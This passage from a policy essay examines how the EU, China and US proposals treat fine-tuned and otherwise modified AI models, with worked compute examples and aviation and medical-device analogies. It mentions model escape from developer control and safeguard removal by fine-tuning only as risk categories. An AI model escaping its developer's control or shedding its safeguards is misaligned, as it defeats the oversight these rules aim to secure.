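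The rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates that year for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, but a mistake in the year seems more likely than a revision, because the guidelines it describes match the text the Commission issued on 18 July 2025. The "Digital Omnibus", a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August.

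If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure:

- If the original has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission uses 10²³ as its rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

### The rule worked through for one model

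Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 25 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³), or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model counts as having systemic risk and the threshold for modifiers is 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how the rule applies to changes other companies might make.

| Change | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
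|---|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes on 100 million tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.0004% | No |
| A company compresses the model | Close to none | About 0% | No |
| A company carries out a large reinforcement-learning run | 6 × 10²⁴ | 20% | No, if it knows or can estimate the original's compute |
| A company carries out a run twice as large | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |
| One company makes three successive changes | 4 × 10²⁴ each | 13% each, 40% together | Unclear |
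| Three companies make one such change each, in sequence | 4 × 10²⁴ each | 13% or less each | Apparently none of them |

The customer's fine-tune would have to be more than 80,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The rule also settles a question that the FRONTIER Act leaves open. The hospital group that uses 10²¹ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is plainly not a provider under the European rule, because the threshold is 100,000 times higher than the compute it used.

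For reinforcement learning, the result can depend on which computing counts as training. The model generates many attempts at each task, and this can use more computing than updating its weights. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, including data the company then discards. Reinforcement-learning attempts appear to fit that description. If the larger run in the table used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for updates and 8 × 10²⁴ for attempts, it would pass the threshold only if the attempts count. Computing used for testing or for training a separate grading model does not count.

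Companies may also estimate their compute with an error margin of 30 per cent. A modifier that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which would exceed the threshold.

The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and give no rule for adding several together. If one company makes all three changes in the table, adding them seems the better reading, because otherwise the company could avoid the rule by splitting its work into stages. Changes made by different companies are harder to add. Each company might know little about the others' work, and the later ones could argue that their "original" is the already modified model, which would raise their threshold slightly. After three such changes, the model has had 40 per cent more training than the original, but no modifier has become its provider.

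The smaller reinforcement-learning run, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the true threshold of 10²⁵ but well above the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴. Its modifier would therefore become a provider only if it could not estimate the original model's compute. The fallback is stricter than the true threshold for every original model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer that keeps its compute secret can leave its customers with more duties. Modifiers of open-weight models can estimate the compute more easily because they can count the weights and need only find out or estimate how much training data the developer used.

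#### Inherited compute and merged models

A modified model can cross the systemic-risk threshold even if the original did not. Suppose the original was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 3 × 10²⁴. The company becomes a provider because it added more than a third of the original compute. The modified model's total includes the original's training compute, so it reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company now has a model with systemic risk.

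If the company adds only 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is still above 10²⁵, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the addition is 31 per cent of the original compute, so the one-third criterion would not make the company a provider. The Commission could still apply its underlying test and argue that the company is a provider because the change in systemic risk is significant.

The same problem is worse for merged models, because the guidelines count the compute used to produce every set of weights that goes into the merge, even though merging itself takes almost none. Merging two models of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each gives a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines treat distillation more leniently, because a distilled model's total leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from.

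#### Customer fine-tunes on the developer's machines

The one-third rule applies only to a company that is separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a closed-weight model through the developer's service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. According to CADE's summary, the AI Office's later FAQ also lists the level of modification and who has operational control of the result as factors.

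A developer that keeps the weights may therefore count as the modifier when its customers fine-tune the model. The fine-tuned versions would then be part of the developer's own model, and its continuing duty to assess systemic risk would cover them. This seems sensible where the developer can see the training data and test the result, but harder to apply where the customer's contract keeps the data private.

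### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

A modifier that becomes a provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it, not the original model. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

If the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

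Accounts differ on whether these risk duties also cover only the modification. The Commission's FAQ describes a modifier's obligations as limited to documenting the modification, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes them as limited to the modification. But the guidelines apply that limit to documentation, copyright and training data, and not in their passage on systemic risk. The limit would make little practical sense there, because a tester can compare a model before and after a modification only by running the whole modified model.

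The security company in the opening example would have none of these obligations unless it used an extraordinary amount of computing. Even if its product became far better at breaking into networks, the company would not be a model provider under the one-third criterion. Because the Commission chose to measure change by compute, nearly all modified versions depend on what the original provider anticipated.

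### How the Code of Practice treats a provider's own updates

The one-third rule never applies to the original provider. Under the guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes made by the provider, or by others on its behalf, count as part of the same model. The provider could double a model's total compute through reinforcement learning without creating a new model, but it would still have to keep the documentation current and continue assessing the risks.

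The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in its safety and security chapter what that continuing assessment involves. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance in another way, and the Commission warns them to expect more requests for access to their models and for information, including about modifications.

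The code assumes that one model will have many versions, which may be fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or fitted with different safeguards. A risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and the most advanced with few or no safeguards. If the code were applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, their developer would have to assess Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, as well as Fable 5.

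Before releasing a model, a signatory completes a full risk assessment and prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, access to additional tools, and more computing power when the model runs.

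The company must complete the full assessment before customers receive a deliberate change of this kind. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It can reuse earlier work that still applies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says companies must carry out the process before a release or a significant update.

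Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or additional training compute, or when more users gain access. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a series of small changes should eventually lead to a new review even if no single change was material.

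The AI Office may not see an updated report until after the update goes on sale. The company must finish the report before release, but has five business days after confirming it to give the office access. It can take up to 15 business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The code therefore requires testing before release, but does not give the government time to repeat the tests.

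The rule for outside modifiers is much weaker. Suppose the original provider spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning and its model becomes much better at cyberattacks. As a signatory, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the new version. If another company makes the same change to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the change falls below the one-third threshold and the company has no such duty. The code partly compensates by calling for signatories to use safeguards that are hard to fine-tune away, and by listing how easily safeguards can be removed as a source of risk. These provisions make the original provider plan for modifications in general, but nobody has to test the particular version that the other company sells.

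### Models judged as safe as one already assessed

The code requires less work from a company if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have completed the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The company must also have enough information about the reference model and no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

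The comparison has three conditions:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

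The company makes this comparison separately for each kind of risk. A version fine-tuned for breaking into networks would probably fail the comparison for cyberattacks because it would score higher, but it might pass for chemical weapons. A version without trained refusals could match the reference on every benchmark and still fail, because the company would know it had removed a safeguard. The conditions therefore catch the removal of a safeguard, which a compute threshold misses.

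A company that passes does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report. If it passes on every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the exemption also covers the outside evaluation that signatories otherwise have to arrange. The weakness is that the company itself makes the comparison, and passing exempts it from the outside scrutiny most likely to find a mistake. The report must justify the company's reliance on the exemption, so the AI Office can still challenge it.

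This method could work for modified versions more generally. Whoever modifies a model could rely on the original's assessment for the risks the change did not affect, and test only for the others. The code allows a company to use another developer's model as the reference, but only if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has the weights but often lacks the other information.

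### Filing and registration in China

Chinese regulators built their system around services that can influence the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation by three lawyers, traces the system to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Under those rules, services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" had to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. Rules on synthetic text, voices and images followed in January 2023 and extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology, not just those that offer the service.

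The Interim Measures for generative AI, also from 2023, apply the same test to services such as chatbots. Providers of public-facing services with these attributes must complete both a security assessment and a filing, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026). Carvao sees an institutional resemblance to CAISI's testing, because both governments want to see powerful models early, but he describes the Chinese system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions.

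A completed filing is weak evidence about the dangers that concern CAISI, because the duty to file depends on a service's possible influence over the public. American or British testers would care more about a model's skill at hacking or chemistry. The security company's product might not count as public-facing, because the company sells it to business clients.

The lighter track is for applications that use someone else's model. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) describes them as applications or functions that "directly call filed models via APIs or other means". Local cyberspace regulators register these applications, while the underlying services complete a national filing.

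That description places a service that calls a filed model unchanged on the lighter track. It fits poorly when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs the result itself, because the company is then calling its own version of the model. On the plain wording, such a company would need a full filing if its service could influence public opinion, however little computing the fine-tune took, which would make China's rule much stricter than Europe's. The wording is less clear about a customer that fine-tunes a filed model through the developer's own service, because the call still goes to the developer but reaches a changed model.

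The published counts show how the two tracks have grown. The first two rows use MLex's figures. The counts for January and February 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and those for March and April come from a later Digital Policy Alert entry.

| Period | Services filed | Applications registered | Registrations per 100 filings |
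|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 35 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 74 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 95 | 79 |

Without the lighter track, regulators would have had 776 full filings in 2025 instead of 446, assuming every registered application had gone ahead. The difference matters because a filing in Beijing takes two months on average. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials there reached that average after introducing one-to-one guidance for companies. Beijing handles more filings than any other authority, with 30 per cent of the country's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). The American AI Security Act would allow about two months for a review, including its extension. A company that updates a fine-tuned model every few weeks could not wait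 that long each time.

These figures show that a government can run separate tracks for original and dependent services and handle hundreds a year. They leave out how many of the filed services are fine-tunes of other companies' models, how many applicants failed, and whether registered applications behave like the models they call. An application can give a filed model new instructions and tools and stay on the lighter track, so regulators learn from registration that the application exists but learn little about how those additions affect the model's behaviour.

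## The case for leaving modified versions out of government testing

The EU's one-third rule exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes another company's model. People who want American law to leave modified versions alone worry about cost, but they disagree about whether to require any tests. Some would have the government test an original frontier model but not what other companies make from it. Others would require no tests and let the courts deal with harm after it happens.

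### Why one test might be enough

The one-test argument runs as follows:

1. A model's dangerous capabilities come mainly from its original training, which only a few companies can afford.
2. Testers who examine the original without its safeguards see nearly the worst that anyone could later get out of it.
3. A test of a modified version would therefore seldom reveal a serious danger that officials did not already know about.
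4. Testing modified versions would use up scarce expert time and burden many small companies.
5. The government should therefore test the original and leave the modified versions alone.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* supports the first premise. It found that training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and put the cost of the largest training runs at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators because they could track the chips and energy a large run needs and predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be. A small fine-tune uses too few chips and too little energy to be tracked this way. The hospital group's 10²¹ FLOP would take under four days on eight chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

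The second premise fits CAISI's existing practice of testing models with reduced safeguards, and it holds even if fine-tuning adds some capability. Suppose testers score hacking ability from 0 to 100, regard 70 as dangerous, and know that fine-tuning adds at most 10 points. If the original scores 50, none of its fine-tuned versions will reach 70. If it scores 80, testers already know that any version made from it may be dangerous. They are unsure whether fine-tuning could make a model dangerous only if the original scores at least 60 but less than 70. This range is as wide as the largest gain from fine-tuning, so the argument is strong if that gain is small, which has to be measured by experiments on fine-tuned models.

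If the original model scores 80 without its safeguards, the public depends on those safeguards, and the test cannot establish whether a particular fine-tune still has them. A supporter of a single test can reply that officials should assume fine-tunes will lack them, and decide on that basis whether the developer can safely publish the weights or open a fine-tuning service. But that would make the test stricter for the original developer, which would have to answer for modifications nobody had yet made.

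### Regulating the developer rather than the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies at the frontier, much as American law regulates banks, instead of regulating models one by one. Its sample wording would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI, which would exempt small developers that modify existing models.

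Much of their argument concerns what counts as a new model. A strict definition would require new disclosures after every minor change to the weights, while a looser one could easily miss important changes. They propose instead that a large developer report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or deploys. The developer would also report any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or a change to an old one.

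This would cover the developer's own updates, and arguably the customer fine-tunes it stores and runs. It would not cover the security company that fine-tunes an open-weight model. Even if that company spent more than $1 billion, a fine-tune built only for cyber tasks might not qualify, because the sample wording counts only work towards models with wide-ranging abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on compulsory tests, but they do not think one examination is enough and argue that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring.

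Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, also concentrates on large developers. Its proposed duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a company would publish a system card, a document on a model's tests and capabilities, when it released a model to the general public in either of two situations:

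- The model is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones in biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research.
- The model has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar or greater capability.

A minor update would not need a new card, but the company's risk report, due every six months, would cover every model it offers to outsiders. The framework has no explicit rule for companies that fine-tune someone else's model, and its financial thresholds would exclude most of them. Ball and Frazier also limit their voluntary testing window to models with "materially new capabilities" and do not discuss fine-tuned models.

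#### When later training adds a great deal

The most serious objection to the one-test position is that its first premise is becoming less true. Ball and Ramakrishnan provide some of the evidence. Developers once spent about 99 per cent of training compute on the first, largest stage. After OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, industry observers estimated that later stages such as reinforcement learning used 10 to 20 per cent. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Models of this type also do better with more computing power to work through a question, and a host can supply that power without any training.

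Large developers made those gains, so rules for large developers would cover them. Those rules would miss a small company that made a similar gain with someone else's weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to systems far behind the frontier, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those systems. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and creating a separate regime if the risky developers are few enough.

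Another answer is to replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold may then make sense. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a capability-based definition. But without a minimum company size, a capability threshold would also cover highly capable fine-tuned models, removing part of the exemption it is meant to preserve.

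A large developer might also avoid the rules by moving its riskiest fine-tuning to a small subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Those methods would not cover an independent customer doing the same fine-tuning.

### Small companies and open-weight models

Testing costs burden small companies most. If preparing for a review costs $500,000, a developer that spent $500 million on training pays 0.1 per cent more, while a company that spent $50,000 on a fine-tune pays ten times its original budget. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues more generally that established companies can absorb the cost of licensing requirements for AI models but start-ups may not be able to, which leaves the survivors with less competition. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education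 company DeepLearning.AI, warns that required tests could help American developers thwart open-source rivals. These are good reasons to exempt small companies that modify models, but much weaker reasons to exempt a large company that substantially modifies someone else's model.

Companies that modify a model may also lack the information a tester wants. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that disclosure duties should typically fall on whoever carried out the first stage of training, because companies that build on the model may know little about that stage. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. But they think the company that sells the final product will usually be responsible for any harm, even if other companies developed the model, ran the hardware and built the service. On that view,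 the security company would be responsible for harm its product caused but would not have to explain how the original developer trained the model.

Ramaswamy and Perault also warn against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that open-weight developers cannot obey. A developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw them or find every copy, so a duty to have all later versions tested would in effect prohibit publication. They claim that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools already use Chinese ones, and fear that American restrictions would increase that share. Castro (2026) adds in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that open-weight models released abroad would remain available online whatever Congress required of American companies.

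Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends exempting open-weight models from the August framework in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that users could fine-tune, compress and combine an open-weight model so quickly that a federal test of the original might be obsolete within days, yet still leave the model with a "misleading government-approved glow". His argument conflicts with the one-test position, which assumes that the original's results carry over to modified versions. He also departs from that position by calling for high-risk deployments to face tests of the system as it runs, including its tools, permissions and network access.

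An exemption can also hurt the companies it is supposed to help. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some people in the industry fear leaving open-weight models out will push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. Small companies that modify models could likewise lose sales to the tested original, even if their own versions were safer. Voluntary tests would reduce this disadvantage, provided CAISI had time for small applicants.

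### Having no compulsory tests at all

Opponents of a testing mandate focus first on the people who misuse models. Hacking and fraud are already illegal, whichever version of a model the offender used. Executive Order 14409 partly follows this approach. As ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* notes, it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of AI-enabled cybercrime under existing law.

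They also doubt that a test can establish that a general-purpose model is safe. Lyons distinguishes risk, where someone can estimate the odds of a known outcome, from uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. He argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed but a language model receives a nearly infinite range of inputs, so a certificate offers at most "a false sense of security". He would rely instead on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits, which show case by case which capabilities and designs cause injury. If that reasoning holds for original models, it also holds for modified ones, although neither Lyons nor Castro discusses fine-tunes specifically.

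Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money for evaluations that companies join voluntarily, but he objects to delay. His comparison with new aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years, is a poor guide to current bills, since the American AI Security Act would allow 60 days at most. But even short reviews add up for a company that updates its model every few weeks. Unless the law made an exception, the company would have to wait even to release a version that fixed a safety fault, and customers would keep using the faulty one in the meantime.

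Helen Toner, the interim executive director of CSET, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally, and that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which outsiders have no access to those models. Encode, an AI policy group, reproduced her remarks.

Liability also has a serious weakness, because it works only after the harm and only against someone who can pay. If a fine-tuned model contributes to $1 billion of damage and its modifier has $5 million, a successful lawsuit recovers at most 0.5 per cent of the loss. The modifier therefore has little financial reason to guard against the largest losses. Ramaswamy and Perault also hold that open-source developers should not be liable for downstream misuse, which would leave some victims worse off. Someone harmed by a freely published fine-tune might be able to sue only the attacker,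 who may be anonymous or abroad.

Lyons answers that Anthropic held back Mythos from general release without a government mandate, and gave selected companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. That is real evidence about how a large developer with a reputation to lose behaves, but hardly any evidence about an obscure modifier. Castro gives a better answer by emphasising the repair of insecure software, because a repaired system resists attacks from both tested and untested models.

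However, repairs take time, and early testing can provide that time. Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI pass its findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If a significant incident seemed imminent, the agency's director could then use a federal response fund to help vulnerable organisations prepare. Those organisations would have no time to prepare if a much more capable fine-tune appeared without notice.

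### Does approval before release restrain speech?

The US First Amendment gives especially strong protection against prior restraint, which means requiring government permission before someone may express something. Castro regards AI models as information products, closer to publishing than to pharmaceuticals, and notes that fraud and defamation laws punish people after publication. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a chatbot's words are speech. If so, a rule that keeps a model off the market until officials approve it also holds back whatever people would have expressed with it.

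This objection may be stronger for modified versions. A campaign group that fine-tunes a model to argue for its cause has made more obviously expressive choices than a company that trains one on a large part of the internet. Requiring the group by law to wait for approval would look much more like censorship than reviewing the original model would.

The reply is that most testing does not restrain speech. A developer that must give CAISI access, but may release the model whatever CAISI finds, does not need permission to speak. A power to stop release is harder to defend but may still be lawful. People do not read a model's weights as they read a book, and a limit based on how well the model breaks into networks does not depend on anyone's opinions. The Supreme Court has also left room for licensing in some circumstances. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down a film-licensing scheme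 but said that under a valid one the censor would have to decide quickly, go to court and prove the case, and a judge would have to rule promptly.

In its comments on federal legislation, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, also suggests that standards and compliance duties should be neutral about content and confined to listed catastrophic harms. It worries that voluntary standards could otherwise become mandatory in practice, through government purchasing or liability rules, and lead developers to suppress lawful speech.

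### Could officials abuse the power to delay a release?

Once companies need permission, Castro argues, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones." He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have been very different if the government could easily have delayed the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, similarly warns that officials could block models to extract political concessions.

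The June export-control order supports these fears to some extent. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Rozenshtein objected that no coherent legal standard governed the decision. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and reports that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

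Requiring approval for every version would give officials more chances to apply this kind of pressure. A developer that updates its model monthly would need permission twelve times a year, and officials could delay any of those updates to win a concession on something else. Someone who trusts CAISI's testers could still prefer a single review for this reason.

But the June order did not depend on a compulsory testing law, and its lesson is mainly about government discretion. Londoño himself wants Congress to pass a statute limited to significant risks, with oversight of regulators. A law can also let the government test models without letting it stop their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but not let it block them. Developers could go ahead if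 CAISI missed its deadline. The institute worries that such a rule would be binding only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up.

Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would give the government a narrow power to stop releases. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could use this power, and only by asking a federal judge. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. It would also have to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under limits like these, the government could test modified versions without gaining much power to suppress them.

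Informal pressure is harder to limit. Stout, a scholar at ICLE, warns that voluntary reviews can become mandatory in practice over time, especially when their standards are classified or opaque. A small company told that its modified model had failed a classified benchmark could do little to contest the result, even if the law left it free to release the model.

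## The case for testing modified versions

Testing only the original model works as long as later changes add little to what the testers saw. Supporters of further testing doubt that later changes will continue to add so little. Some want the government to retest a model whenever it changes substantially. Others want the government to test the whole product in use, including safeguards, tools and any other models it works with, no matter which company put it together.

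### Why a test goes out of date

Josh Gottheimer's reasons for the American AI Security Act apply to testing in general. MeriTalk reported that he said in November it was important "to make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed". In June he had complained that the president's executive order "lacks real teeth" because it is purely voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He did not give a separate reason for testing modified versions on either occasion, although his bill would require a review after a substantial modification. But his general reason extends to them, because a review of a version that the developer has since replaced does not examine the model people will use.

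Small changes can also add up. In the earlier example, testers considered a hacking score of 70 dangerous, the original model scored 50, and fine-tuning could add at most 10 points. If that limit applies to each round of training, three updates that add 7 points each would bring the score to 71. A developer that compared each update only with the previous one would never see a large change, so it has to compare each update with the last version the government tested.

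A compute threshold would miss this kind of change. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) calls training compute a screen rather than a definition of risk. Companies can arrange their training to stay below the threshold, and better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less compute. Cheap further training can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold. De Mooy wants officials to test for dangerous capabilities, look for "material post-training changes" and consider how widely a developer releases a model.

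The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but this makes a difference only when the fine-tuning uses a lot of compute. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fine-tune of 10²¹ FLOP brings the total to 9.0001 × 10²⁵, still below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. A model that was already above the threshold stays above it. In both cases, the total gives almost no information about how the fine-tuning changed the model.

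De Mooy does not explain how officials would detect a material change. Developers could report their changes, but they would be judging their own work. Officials could instead regularly run a short set of tests on publicly available services. This would catch some unreported changes, but only after customers had the new version.

A rule limited to new models also gives developers a reason to release a much more capable model as an update. Under such a rule, a new model might have to wait up to 60 days for a review, while an update could go out the same day. Aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem for decades.

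### Aircraft: whoever changes the design applies

A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Until the early 1940s, a manufacturer that wanted to offer a different engine in an approved aeroplane had to apply for a new certificate. Safety standards then began to change quickly, which made a new application much more demanding, so the FAA's predecessor limited the requirement to very extensive changes.

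The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) reports that manufacturers later brought out fewer completely new designs and made more changes to old ones. Each model differed little from the one before, but the latest could differ considerably from the original without having to meet all the current standards. Some aeroplanes then in production had evolved from models certified 25 years earlier. This shows how far a product can drift from the version that regulators examined when each step looks small. The FAA did not consider these aeroplanes unsafe, and it attributed the trend partly to the enormous cost of developing new products, so the history doesn't prove that manufacturers were dodging reviews.

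The present rules are in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), under *Supplemental Type Certificates*, *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* and *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*. Suppose an independent company wants to fit a new engine to another manufacturer's aeroplane:

1. The FAA considers whether the change is so extensive that the aeroplane needs a substantially complete investigation. If so, the company must apply for a new type certificate.
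2. If the change is major but less extensive than that, the company must apply for a supplemental type certificate. The original manufacturer could choose to amend its own certificate instead.
3. The FAA decides whether the change is significant, taking into account all previous relevant changes to the design. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.
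4. The company shows that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the standards in force when it applied. Older standards can be enough if the change is not significant, and for areas it does not affect.
5. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a supplemental certificate, which consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change.

Much of this would suit AI models. The security company that fine-tunes a model for hacking would have to apply, since it made the change, but it would not have to repeat everything the original developer had shown. The FAA also looks at earlier changes, so under the same approach three updates of 7 points each would count together.

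The rule about assumptions may be the most useful part. Suppose CAISI judged a model's risk acceptable on the assumption that a filter would block requests for help with cyberattacks. A host that removed the filter would make that assumption false, even without using any training compute or changing the weights. Under a rule like the FAA's, the removal would count as significant.

The comparison is weaker for working out which areas a change affects. Engineers can usually trace how a new engine affects an aeroplane's weight, mountings and fuel supply, but nobody can reliably tell from a fine-tuned model's weights which abilities have changed. Testers would have to check areas that the modifier believed it had left alone, which reduces the saving.

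A supplemental certificate also requires an original one. CAISI issues none, and the executive order's cyber benchmark is classified, so a modifier would not know what standard to meet. As a partial remedy, De Mooy suggests that officials could publish the capability level that brings a model under review without publishing the tests. Export-control rules have long published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

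Enforcement would be harder too. Officials can inspect and ground an altered aeroplane, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can post it online under a false name, and officials cannot stop people from using the copies.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The aviation procedure would be slow for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid some of this delay. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

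The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays from two makes of scanner, and expects to add a third:

1. The manufacturer describes the planned change. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
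2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and releasing the update. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance. Here, the software might have to find 95 per cent of the collapsed lungs in images it did not meet in training.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks. Retraining for the third scanner might make the software worse with the first two, so the protocol includes tests on all three.
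4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it cannot resolve its objections to the plan, it may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.
5. The manufacturer later makes the change and runs the tests. If the software finds 96 per cent of the collapsed lungs and meets the plan's other conditions, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record. If it finds only 93 per cent, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission before releasing that version.

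The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, still recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

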